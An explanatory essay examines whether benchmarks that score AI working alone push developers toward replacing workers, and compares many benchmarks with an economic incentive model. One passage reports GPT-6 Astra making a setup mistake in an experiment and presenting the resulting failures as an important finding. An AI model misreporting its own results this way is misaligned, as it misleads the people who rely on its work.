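# Do AI capability benchmarks push developers toward replacing people rather than assisting them?

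## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Researchers and companies compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In most benchmarks, the AI system does the tasks alone and is scored on the results. Some economists and computer scientists argue that testing systems this way affects what developers build. They argue that developers who compete on how well a system does a person's work without the person will produce systems that take over the work, and will put less effort into systems that help people do it.

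A test's result can depend heavily on who takes it. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave programming tasks drawn from the same 45 templates to AI systems alone, to programmers alone, and to programmers with an AI assistant. The tasks came with starter code and a written brief. Like real projects, they included vague requirements, specifications in the form of diagrams, and old code with little documentation. A solution had to pass every hidden test to count. Working alone, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, passed 0.67% of the tasks, or 3 in 450. The 45 human participants, students and recent graduates in computing, passed 18.89% without AI and 31.11% when they could use Copilot as they liked.

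The assistant raised the programmers' pass rate by about 12 percentage points, although its near-zero score when working alone would suggest it was useless for this work. Luo and colleagues kept a template only if AI agents almost always failed it in advance trials, which explains the near-zero score and makes the contrast larger than it would be on ordinary tasks. Their models also date from mid-2025, and they expect better ones to solve some of these tasks without a person. Even so, the assistant's score alone and the programmers' score with its help measure different things, and nobody could have worked out the second from the first.

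A solo benchmark scores an AI system that completes a task without a person's help, as in Luo and colleagues' test of Copilot alone. A better-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects. The score depends on whether the system's code passes tests that the original programmers wrote, according to *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. Many of the systems that take such tests are agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor over many steps to finish a task. Some solo benchmarks include people, but only to provide a human baseline, which is their score on the same tasks, for comparison with the AI's. A team evaluation scores a person and an AI system working on a task together.

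In economics, automation means that a machine takes over a task a worker used to do, and augmentation means that the worker keeps the task and does it better or faster with the machine. Both terms apply to tasks, and a job usually contains many tasks. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of radiologists. An official database lists 27 tasks for the occupation, including reading mammograms, comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors. Software that reads mammograms automates one of these tasks. Whether it also replaces a radiologist depends on how the hospital uses the time saved, which a score on image reading cannot show.

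### Turing's test and Licklider's partnership

The idea of testing a machine against a person goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game". An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. People in this test compete against the machine or judge it, but do not work with it.

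Turing noticed that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine could play the game well anyway. Near the end of the paper, he hoped that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

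Today's benchmarks have less to do with imitating people than the titles of their critics' papers suggest. They still test machines working unaided on tasks that people already do, often with human performance as the mark to beat, so "imitation" describes the choice of tasks fairly well. It describes the scoring rather poorly. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives no credit for code that looks as if a person wrote it.

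Ten years after Turing, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a different aim in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. As informal evidence, he described a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant how to plot them. A computer that plotted the graphs would have augmented Licklider's work and automated part of his assistant's. The same machine can generally be described as augmenting or automating work, depending on whose work is considered.

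Licklider also distinguished his partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The people who remained did whatever had proved impossible to automate, and were there, he wrote, "more to help than to be helped". The distinction still matters for team evaluations, because a person who only fills gaps in an agent's work also counts as half of a team. Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually do most of the thinking. He estimated that the partnership would last 15 years before then, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

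### The claim as its authors state it

Brynjolfsson's essay argues that technologists, business executives and policy-makers have "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation." "Excess" here means stronger than would be good for society as a whole. Economic theory shows that markets give efficient results under certain conditions, but those conditions fail when innovations change what it is possible to produce, or when a decision has costs for people outside the bargain. For example, an employer who automates a job does not pay for the harm that unemployment does to the worker's town, so the employer's incentive to automate can be too strong.

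Brynjolfsson explains the pull on technologists by how researchers choose problems. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student wants one that is new, useful and achievable. A task that people already perform is a safe choice because it is known to be possible. Brynjolfsson thinks it is also an unambitious one. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed, from herding sheep to weaving tunics, he writes, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but nothing close to modern health or living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not yet exist. The "trap" of his title is political as well as economic, because people whose labour nobody needs lose their bargaining power, and with it the means to improve their position. The effect on wages is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

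Benchmarks play only a small part in that essay, but they are central to *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025), a paper for one of the main machine-learning conferences. Haupt and Brynjolfsson start from the premise that benchmarks direct research. They observe that current benchmarks commonly test systems "in the absence of humans" and call for more "centaur evaluations", their name for team evaluations, which they expect to turn development toward augmentation. On the project's website, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, Andreas Haupt says that "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily". His causal claim is that if researchers measure how language models do on human tasks, they will improve the models at those tasks and not at working with people.

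The same web page lists three faults of solo benchmarks. First, strong models soon reach the top of the scale, after which the scores no longer distinguish between them. Second, the tests miss qualities that show only in use, such as whether a person can check the output. Third, they reward systems that replace people. Only the third fault is at issue here. The first would make a benchmark a poor measure even if it had no effect on anyone's job.

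Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a closely related argument in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They point out that machine-learning researchers conventionally call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats the human baseline. The paper calls this the "Replacement Paradigm" and argues that it steers development, without anyone intending it, toward substitutes for human labour and thought. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues would still keep solo tests as a cheap first screening, and they accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, must be tested alone.

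The two groups want somewhat different things from the change. Brynjolfsson, writing alone and with Haupt, mainly wants human labour to stay valuable. Kulveit and colleagues state the same concern, but they also expect team evaluations to produce AI that cooperates better. They name abilities that solo tests seldom reward: asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what a particular user wants, and helping that user learn. AI could improve in these ways even if team evaluations had no effect on employment.

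Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a version of the complaint about coding agents in which jobs are a minor concern. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, they describe the research as "fixated on autonomous task completion" and worry mainly that this is wasteful. They argue that agents can now write working code, and that users are held back by the work of explaining what they want, checking what they get and correcting the agent midway. Harder benchmarks for agents working alone do little to help with any of these. Wang and colleagues rightly present this as a hypothesis about where the next gains lie.

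The broadest statement came in August 2026, in a Policy Forum article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five co-authors. The article proposes three standpoints for judging AI, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, a Cambridge research centre to which one of the authors belongs. "Diversity" concerns whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a given role, "partnership" whether working with AI empowers people, and "systemicity" whether a use of AI benefits society overall. Partnership includes effects that build up slowly, such as overreliance and the loss of skills. It therefore requires more than a better joint result, since a team could score well this year while its human member forgot how to do the work.

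### Five links that can each be true or false

All these are position papers, essays or policy articles. They argue for a change, and none of them reports an experiment in which developers switched to a different benchmark and then built different products. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project page says that their own centaur evaluations are still in preparation. The claim therefore has to be judged piece by piece, on evidence that other people mostly gathered for other purposes. It comes apart into five links:

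1. Benchmarks reward solo work. This would be false if the tests that developers care about gave real credit for what a collaborator needs, such as a well-chosen question.
2. Developers build toward the scores. They might instead treat benchmarks as publicity and design their products from other evidence.
3. Gains in solo work do not carry over fully to assistance. If they did, training a system to work alone would improve it just as much as a helper, and the choice of test would hardly matter.
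4. Benchmarks add something to what the market already demands. If customers would pay for replacement anyway, a different leaderboard would change little.
5. Augmentation is better for workers than automation.

The first four must all hold for the causal claim to be true. The fifth makes the claim a criticism, since someone who thought automation was better for workers could accept the other four and be pleased. Each of the five can also be partly true. For example, solo gains might carry over well in one line of work and badly in another, in which case the push from benchmarks would be strong in the first and negligible in the second.

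The idea that solo skill might not carry over is probably the least intuitive of the five, and METR's work on coding gives a small illustration. METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent's code passed the project maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Eleven had failed the maintainers' tests, and all eleven had a missing or incorrect core function. The other four had passed, but none included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. The issues came from an earlier METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). That trial let 16 developers use AI on a random selection of their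 tasks, and they were slower with it than without it.

METR suggests that unfinished work of this kind helps explain the slowdown, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. METR roughly estimates that an agent's submission needed 42 minutes of repair on average, while the original job took the maintainers 1.3 hours, so a draft that took no time to get should still have saved time. Some of the loss presumably came from the interaction between developers and the AI, which a score for the AI working alone does not measure. The case shows that a model's skill when working alone can differ from its usefulness to people, but the models are too old for it to show much about the size of that difference now.

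Brynjolfsson also implicitly disagrees with Wang and colleagues about whether the market favours automation or augmentation. He gives many reasons for managers to automate that have nothing to do with benchmarks, including that labour is the largest item in most budgets and that swapping a machine into an existing task requires little reorganisation. In that case, benchmarks may only reinforce existing demand for automation. Wang and colleagues cite developer surveys and industry reports in which users ask for more control over their tools, which suggests a demand for augmentation that researchers are failing to meet. Both could be right, since the managers who buy the software and the programmers who use it may want different things. Economic theory offers limited help because, as Kulveit and colleagues remark, existing models explain the direction of technology by prices and policy and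 seldom include leaderboards.

Brynjolfsson grants that automation raises productivity and often removes dangerous or dull work first, but he objects to who receives the gains. If he were wrong about that, the argument that augmentation is better for workers would fail. Wang and colleagues could still argue that solo benchmarks lead to less useful tools, and Kulveit and colleagues could still argue that they lead to less cooperative ones.

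## How to tell whether a benchmark rewards replacing people

Of the five links, the claim that benchmarks reward solo work is the easiest to check, because most benchmarks have published rules. Four questions bring out what matters in those rules:

1. Who acts during the task? It may be the AI system alone, the system and a real person, or the system and a simulated user, which is an AI model that plays the part of a person.
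2. What may a person contribute? Someone who can only answer the system's questions has a much smaller part than someone who can change its plan or finish the work.
3. What counts as success? The scoring may depend only on the finished product, or it may also give credit for things that matter to a partner, such as how easily a person can check the work.
4. What is the yardstick? A score can stand beside those of other AI systems, of people working without AI, or of people working with it.

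A benchmark rewards replacement most directly if the system works alone, is scored only on the finished product, and is compared with the person who would otherwise do the job. These features don't establish why the makers built the test or what a company will do with a system that scores well.

A benchmark's human baseline is easy to overlook. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a trial by Mercor, which recruits professionals to help AI developers train and test models. Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. Working without AI, they scored about 37% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes on each, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

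An accounting firm can conclude from the model's full marks that it can do these well-defined tasks in place of a junior accountant. To find out whether an accountant should work with the model, the firm would need to compare the model alone with the two together. Accuracy on these tasks could not show any benefit from adding the accountant, because the model's score could not go any higher. Any benefit would have to come from something the tasks left out, such as noticing that the client had sent the wrong records.

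### Six benchmarks and their scores

The table below applies the questions to six benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro tests programming, and GDPval tests professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects. METR's time horizons are based mostly on software tasks of different lengths. Tau-bench tests customer service, and the Epoch Automation Reports cover the everyday work of one research group.

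| Benchmark | Who acts | What a person may contribute | What counts as success | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | AI agent | Nothing after the written task | The code passes the project's tests | Other AI systems |
| GDPval | AI model | Nothing after the written task | Expert graders rate the work at least as good as an expert's | An experienced professional doing the same task |
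| Remote Labor Index | AI agent | Nothing after the client's brief | A reasonable client would accept the work | The freelancer's original work |
| METR's time horizons | AI agent | Nothing after the written task | The agent completes the task | The time skilled people need for it |
| tau-bench | AI agent and a simulated customer | The simulated customer makes a request and answers questions | The company's records end up in the right state | Other AI systems |
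| Epoch Automation Reports | AI model | Nothing after the assignment | The work meets the items on a checklist | The standard for Epoch's own staff |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified and keeps the basic rule that the code must pass tests. It gives no credit for explaining changes clearly, and the agent can't ask anyone about a vague bug description. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of its tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro solved 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Both companies have since released newer models.

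*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* explains that an AI model and a second expert do each task separately, and a third expert grades the results without knowing which is which. It says a typical task would take an expert four to seven hours. GDPval involves many people, but those who do the tasks compete with the AI rather than work with it.

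Mercor publishes a leaderboard of 2026 results with two scores for each model, one on the public GDPval tasks and one on Mercor's own extended version. The top five models score 78.6% to 86.0% on the public tasks and 57.8% to 65.3% on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest public score of the five but the highest extended score, so a lead of a few points on the public tasks means little. The lower extended scores do not by themselves show that developers trained their models on the public tasks, because the extended tasks may be harder.

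OpenAI presents GDPval as a guide to augmentation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the company as saying that the test shows where AI can take over routine tasks so that people have more time for creative work and judgment. An employer could equally use the same score to decide that it needs fewer people, because a score on one task does not determine what happens to the job, as with Brynjolfsson's radiologists. Transformer points out that self-contained projects leave out meetings and the time it takes to win a client's trust. It also objects that new employees learn by doing routine tasks, so handing those tasks to AI may do some harm even if experts benefit.

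The Remote Labor Index goes further than GDPval because each project is a complete paid job. Scale AI, which built it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that freelance work gives the clearest view of what agents can do "on their own". The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The agent gets the brief and the files, and evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's work to judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index leaves out the chance a freelancer has to send a draft and revise it after the client comments.

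Scores on the index are low but rising quickly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports July scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index started in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5%.

METR's time horizon measures an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR first records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes. In its first estimates, in March 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and newer models have scored far higher. The scale depends on people's times, but people take no part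 in the task once the agent starts.

Tau-bench is the hardest of the six to classify. The agent works for a company and messages an AI model that plays a customer. It must find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policies and update the company's records correctly. The latest version, which the software company Sierra built for banking, has 97 tasks and 700 interconnected policy documents. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, first with 59.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 among the top five with 55.7%. The margins of error are plus or minus eight or nine points, so the test cannot yet rank the leading models.

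One way to tell whether a benchmark with a person or simulated user in it rewards replacing people is to check whose role that person has. In tau-bench, the person is the customer, and the employee who used to answer the customer has no part. The benchmark is a partial exception to the complaint that benchmarks ignore collaboration, because an agent that asks the customer good questions has an advantage, but an agent with a perfect score could do the employee's job. A test of augmentation in the same setting would have an employee talk to the customer while the AI looked up the policies.

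The Epoch Automation Reports come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They grew out of one researcher's experiment, which he described on Epoch's website as an attempt to get the best agents to do his own job. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

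Newer models did not change the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A score of 65% is a fail if the goal is automation. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work on each of the October tasks, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The score is hard to interpret if the goal is assistance, because the usefulness of the work depends on how long a person needs to find and fix its faults. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague who took over the draft would have to notice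 that one of its main results came from a set-up mistake, which could take longer than filling an obvious gap.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. In this small example, a good solo result coincided with automation, though Epoch was acting as a customer rather than a developer of AI.

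### Which jobs the tests cover

Six well-known tests may not be typical of benchmarks in general. The widest survey so far, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026; separate from the Wang and Yang essay on coding agents), covers 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. It includes only benchmarks that put an agent in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and have at least some tasks that resemble real work.

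Wang and colleagues used an AI model to match the benchmark tasks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and what people do in them. Where a benchmark had thousands of similar tasks, they sampled them, leaving about 10,300 tasks to match. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%. They then compared the benchmarks with employment and pay across the US labour market.

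They found that the tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, mainly in programming. Computing and mathematics occupations account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law for 0.3%. The team estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so physical work cannot explain the gap. The benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers. They rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

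Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience". Benchmark makers prefer tasks that they can state fully in writing and check automatically. Software suits them because many projects already have tests that show whether new code works. A manager's decision is harder to test this way because it may have several competing aims, and its results may take a year to appear.

The explanation is plausible, but the survey shows only the pattern and includes no evidence from benchmark makers about their reasons. Many benchmark makers are programmers and may have started with the work they know best, and software companies were early customers for AI. Some concentration on programming makes sense because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that can program may be useful in many other kinds of work.

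In October 2026 Mercor published a similar map. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it supplies experts to AI developers, serving what it calls a "race to automate every task in the economy". It also makes benchmarks and could sell new ones for occupations that have none. Its methods, which it describes in some detail, are therefore worth examining closely.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses 29 benchmarks and the same government database. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions correspond to it. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

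The two surveys seem to disagree about law because they measure different things. Law is almost absent from the examples that Wang and colleagues counted, but Mercor finds coverage in five of seven legal occupations. Mercor counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is, so a few legal questions can produce wide coverage. Mercor also limited how many benchmarks it took from each field to keep software engineering from dominating, which makes the other fields look better covered than they are in the benchmarks that researchers commonly use.

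Mercor also found that benchmarks tend to cover occupations with a large total wage bill first. For example, they cover lawyers' tasks well but those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly at all. Wang and colleagues, however, found little sign that benchmarks focus on the work with the most economic value. Mercor chose its 29 benchmarks partly for their economic relevance, so the pattern it found may partly reflect that selection. The company calls its results provisional and says that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look too low, so the true uncovered share of working hours is probably below 90%.

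Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the research company SemiAnalysis, argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing a benchmark's subjects by their share of economic output is a mistake. They say many tasks are not worth the price of the best models, so tests of those models should concentrate on fields where the models will make the most difference. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Their argument suits readers who follow the most advanced models, but it is less helpful to a court clerk who wants to know what AI can do.

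### Whether a person has any part in the test

The occupations that benchmarks cover don't determine whether people take part in the tests. A legal benchmark can have an AI system write a contract alone, and a programming benchmark can score programmers working with an assistant, as Luo and colleagues did. If AI systems worked alone in every benchmark, the benchmarks would reward only solo work, even if they covered nursing, management and other occupations in proportion to their place in the economy.

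Adding benchmarks for more occupations might worsen the problem that Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe. If benchmarks that test AI working alone steer developers toward replacing people, the push should be strongest in programming, which has the most of them, and weakest in occupations that have none. Wang and colleagues recommend more benchmarks for management and law, and Mercor hopes to help fill the gaps on its map. Unless the new benchmarks include people in the tasks, they would extend the same incentive to more jobs.

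Neither survey counts how many benchmarks include a human participant, so neither can provide a percentage. Wang and colleagues classify what each task is about but don't record who takes part. Mercor could not have produced a fair count from its list, because it selected benchmarks in which the AI does the work and left out those in which the AI advises a user. The claim that most benchmarks test AI alone is therefore a judgment based on well-known examples. It is very likely correct, since those examples rarely include a person.

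A count would also depend on which benchmarks it covered and whether it accepted simulated people, which would make the figure noticeably higher than requiring real ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 43 benchmarks. One is ColBench, in which an AI model plays a human collaborator and answers the agent's questions about a piece of software. ColBench makes up about 2% of the benchmarks but, with 20,020 tasks, about 28% of the tasks. Another, TheAgentCompany, places the agent in an imaginary software firm and lets it message simulated colleagues. The survey does not include Tau-bench. Tests with real people exist, but they are expensive and usually small.

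### The case for testing AI alone

The convenience that Wang and colleagues describe is also the best practical argument for solo tests. WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, gives an agent a simulated workplace with an inbox, a calendar and a customer database. A program compares the final state of the databases with the correct one, so no person has to check the results. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models on WorkBench's 690 tasks. Based on their estimates per task, a full run costs about $245 with Claude Fable 5 and about $2 with the cheapest model. By contrast, Luo and colleagues needed 45 programmers to measure how much one assistant helped.

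Solo tests are also easy to repeat. The best agent completed 43% of WorkBench in 2024, and Fable 5 completed 97.7% in June 2026. Styles and Miller had corrected errors in the benchmark in the meantime, so they ran the old model, GPT-4, on both versions. Its score rose from 49% to 57%, so part of the apparent progress came from the corrections. This kind of comparison is harder in a study with people, because they would remember the tasks. However, reusing the same tasks can inflate scores if newer models have seen the answers in training. WorkBench has been public since 2024, so Styles and Miller treat the improvement over time as an upper bound.

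Some systems will also run unsupervised, and they must be tested that way. WorkBench records harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person. These occurred in 26% of tasks with GPT-4 and 1.9% with Fable 5. A company that plans to let an agent answer email overnight needs to know how often an agent causes them without supervision. If a person caught some of the mistakes during the test, the agent would look safer than it would be in use. Kulveit and colleagues make the same exception for self-driving cars.

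Solo tests can also show how close AI is to replacing people, which is useful to know whether or not one welcomes it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam after hearing predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. "So, we created this exam to verify this claim," Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The exam has 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals. In July 2026 the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of them. The exam gives no partial credit, which suits a test of whether agents can outperform people but not a test of how well they assist, because an analyst might still find a nearly correct financial model useful.

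A solo score can even help people decide how to share work with an agent. Wang and colleagues group tasks into levels of complexity by number of steps, and define an agent's autonomy as the highest level at which it succeeds often enough for the user's purposes. They prefer counting steps to METR's method of timing people, because a person's time depends on their ability as well as the task's difficulty. In their example, a user wants an agent to program a learning algorithm and requires an 80% chance of success. The agent succeeds less often than that on tasks of that size, so under their method the user should split the job into smaller parts and give those to the agent.

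Wang and colleagues treat the difference between automation and augmentation as partly a matter of scale. An agent that writes a short sorting program without help has automated that task, but if the program is for a lecture someone else is preparing, the agent has also augmented the lecturer's work. A benchmark in which the agent works alone is therefore not always a test of replacement. This argument applies better to small tasks than to the Remote Labor Index, where the agent delivers everything the client paid for.

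Such records don't show how well an agent deals with the person it is working for. In one WorkBench task, a user thinks a colleague called Dmitri might have overdue work and asks the agent to check and, if so, book a meeting with him. Dmitri has two unfinished tasks due that day, but nothing overdue. An agent that Styles and Miller describe booked the meeting anyway and failed the task. A good assistant might have explained the situation and asked whether the user still wanted to meet. An agent that asked this would have passed, but only because the correct result was to leave the calendar unchanged. If the task had required a meeting, an agent that stopped to ask would have failed, because WorkBench has nobody to answer it.

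## How to tell whether developers build toward benchmark scores

Benchmarks that reward AI for working alone can change AI products only if developers respond to the scores. Developers clearly pay some attention, since they usually publish scores when they release a model. A company can respond by choosing which results to publish, which costs little, or by buying different training data, which costs more and changes the product. The argument against these benchmarks depends on the second response, but there is much better evidence for the first.

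### An economic model of the developer's choice

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models benchmarking as a two-player game. A designer decides how much each test item counts toward a published score, and a developer then decides where to put its effort. Andreas Haupt, who called for centaur evaluations with Brynjolfsson, and his coauthors adapted the game from a 1991 model of workers with several duties by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If an employer pays for only some of the duties, the worker has a reason to neglect the others. For example, teachers may drill pupils for a test and neglect everything else.

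| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The developer's effort on each activity, such as preparing training examples |
| y | The AI system's result on each test item |
| A | How much each activity improves each item |
| C | What effort costs, including how far work on one activity raises the cost of another |
| Σ | The noise: how much the results vary by chance, and whether they vary together |
| r | How strongly the developer dislikes risk |
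| v | How much each item counts toward the published score, s |
| w | How much an improvement on each item is worth to society |

The results are y = Aa + noise, where a is effort. The score, s = v′y, is the sum of each item's result multiplied by its weight. Effort costs ½a′Ca, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

The developer wants a high score but dislikes effort and risk. It adds effort to each activity until the burden of a little more would equal the score gained. The extra burden is Ca and the extra score is A′v, so the developer chooses a∗ = C⁻¹A′v. Its dislike of risk doesn't affect this choice, because effort in this model doesn't change how noisy the results are. The results then change by Mv on average, where M = AC⁻¹A′. M measures how easily each item improves, given the burden of effort and its effect on the results.

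The designer wants to maximize the benefit to society minus the costs of the developer's effort and risk. The best weights are v∗ = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw. If the developer doesn't mind risk (r = 0), this normally reduces to v∗ = w, so each item should be weighted by its value to society.

Noise lowers the weight an item should get. For a single item, the formula becomes v∗ = wx/(x + rs), where x is how easily the item improves and s is here the variance of its noise. Suppose that solo success and help to a person are unconnected, that each is worth 1, and that x and r are both 1. If the variance is 0.25 for solo success and 1 for help, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.5. Results that involve people are probably noisier, because people's skills vary so much. A team evaluation should then get less weight than its social value suggests, unless it has enough participants to reduce the noise.

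### Two cases with numbers

Two invented cases show what the model implies for solo benchmarks. Item 1 is the AI's success when working alone, and item 2 is how much it helps a person. The developer's two activities are training the AI to work alone and training it to work with people.

In the first case, each activity improves only its own item, so A is the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The cost matrix is C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The 0.5 means that effort on one activity makes the other more expensive, as it would if both needed the same engineers and computers. Suppose the designer scores only solo success, with a weight of 1. The developer chooses a₁, its effort on solo training, so that a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 1, where a₂ is its effort on training with people. Training with people adds nothing to the score, so 0.5a₁ + a₂ = 0. This gives a₁ = 1.33 and a₂ = −0.67. If zero stands for effort before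 the benchmark existed, the developer has moved effort away from training with people. Solo success improves by 1.33 and help gets worse by 0.67.

In the second case, the two activities don't compete, so C is the identity matrix. Solo training now also makes the AI a better assistant. With this spillover set at 0.8, A = [[1, 0], [0.8, 1]]. A developer scored on solo success puts one unit of effort into solo training and none into training with people, which improves solo success by 1 and help by 0.8. If the designer scores help instead, the developer puts one unit into training with people and, because of the spillover, 0.8 units into solo training. Solo success then improves by 0.8 and help by 1.64.

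| Conditions | Item scored | Change in solo success | Change in help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities compete (0.5), no spillover | Solo success | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| No competition, spillover of 0.8 | Solo success | +1 | +0.8 |
| No competition, spillover of 0.8 | Help | +0.8 | +1.64 |
| Activities compete (0.5), spillover of 0.8 | Solo success | +1.33 | +0.4 |

In the last row, which combines the two cases, help improves even though the designer scores only solo success and the activities compete. In examples of this form, a solo benchmark makes assistance worse only if the spillover is smaller than 0.5, the amount by which the activities compete. The size of the push therefore depends on the spillover, which researchers can measure only by testing AI systems with people.

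The choice of benchmark still matters even when the spillover is large. In the second case, AI's ability to help improves about twice as much when benchmarks score help as when they score solo success. A critic could accept that solo benchmarks have made AI more helpful and still object that other benchmarks would have made it much more so.

Haupt and colleagues also consider two developers competing for first place. For a given set of weights, both divide their effort in the same proportions as before, but they work harder if the prize for winning is larger. A race to top the leaderboard would therefore lead developers to put more effort into the same mix of work.

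The model assumes that developers want high scores, so it cannot be evidence that they do. It also leaves out customers. If customers pay for solo work, that influences the developer in the same way as a higher weight on item 1.

### An audit of older test questions

The best weight for a test item depends on its value to society, how easily scores on it improve, and how noisy those scores are. Haupt and colleagues then estimated all three for real test items. They used workers' preferences to estimate value, but acknowledged that consumers, students and others also have a stake.

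The preferences come from WORKBank, a survey described in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, 2025). Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers rated, from one to five, how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The survey covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations, according to *From Tool to Agent* (2026). Workers generally favored automating repetitive, low-value tasks. Across occupations, they tended to prefer a level of human involvement in the middle of the scale.

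The test items come from OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests. It includes MMLU, which covers school and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, in which the AI picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. Haupt and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 name up to five broad work activities that each item draws on, such as "analyzing data". The first activity had a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. They did this once with instructions describing an AI working alone and once with instructions describing one working beside a person.

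With the automation instructions, only 6% of the weight fell on activities where workers would welcome AI whether it took over the task or helped with it. Under both sets of instructions, 27% to 29% fell on activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement.

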